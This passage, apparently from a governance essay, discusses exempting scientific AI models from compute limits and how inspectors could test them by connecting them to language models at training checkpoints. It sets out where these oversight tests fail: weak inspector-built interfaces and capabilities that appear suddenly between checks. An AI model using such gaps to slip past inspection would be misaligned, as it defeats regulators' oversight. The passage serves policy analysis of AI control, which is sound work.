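Scientists could still use the model by submitting proteins or weather data and receiving the results, but those results could also be given to a language model. A weather service barred from connecting its model to a chatbot still has to publish its forecasts, and anyone can paste a forecast into a chatbot. Custody can prevent trained connections, but using it to prevent tool calling as well would make the scientific model useless to the people it was built for.

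Running a protein model only in an approved data centre can still reduce misuse, because the operator can limit the number of requests, check who is making them and refuse dangerous ones. That would help a government that wants to restrict access to scientific tools.

These controls would also have to be in place before anyone released the weights, because governments could do little about copies that were already public. Scher and colleagues accept this for language models. A model with 98 billion parameters takes up about 196 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Many scientists also publish their weights so that others can check and adapt the model, and a rule that ended this practice would remove one of the reasons for exempting science.

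### Testing with an interface built by inspectors

Inspectors could also build a retrofit themselves to find out what it would do. Before a developer released an exempt model, the inspectors would connect it to the best publicly available language model and run the four-part test on the combination. If the scientific model added to the system's ability to plan, write software or do AI research, it would lose its exemption.

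This would cost little compared with the original training. By the earlier estimates, computing for a complete retrofit project costs $14,000 to $65,000, while training a model with 10^24 FLOP costs about $3.2 million. Staff would cost more than the computing, but the inspectors could reuse much of their software. The MIRI draft already gives the technical body access to models during training, and MIRI's summary describes a power to test new models in secret to update the compute limits. Inspectors could include an interface retrofit in those tests.

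A bad result would be good evidence that the exemption had failed, but a good result would be much less reassuring because the inspectors might have built a poor connection. For example, inspectors who had tested ESM3 only through BioReason-Pro might have concluded that ESM3 had little to offer. A developer with more time, better training data or a newer language model might find abilities that the official test missed.

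Inspectors could reduce this risk by trying several kinds of connection, training a copy of the scientific model directly on text, and paying outside teams for each ability they find. Some doubt would remain, and the test would no longer be cheap because it would require a research project.

The test also comes late, when a dangerous model might already exist. Inspectors could instead test the scientific model several times during training, for example after 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and stop the run if its contribution to general tasks began to rise. This would work if such abilities appeared gradually, but if they appeared suddenly between two tests, the inspectors would discover a dangerous system after helping to build it, and would have to secure both the model and their own interface.
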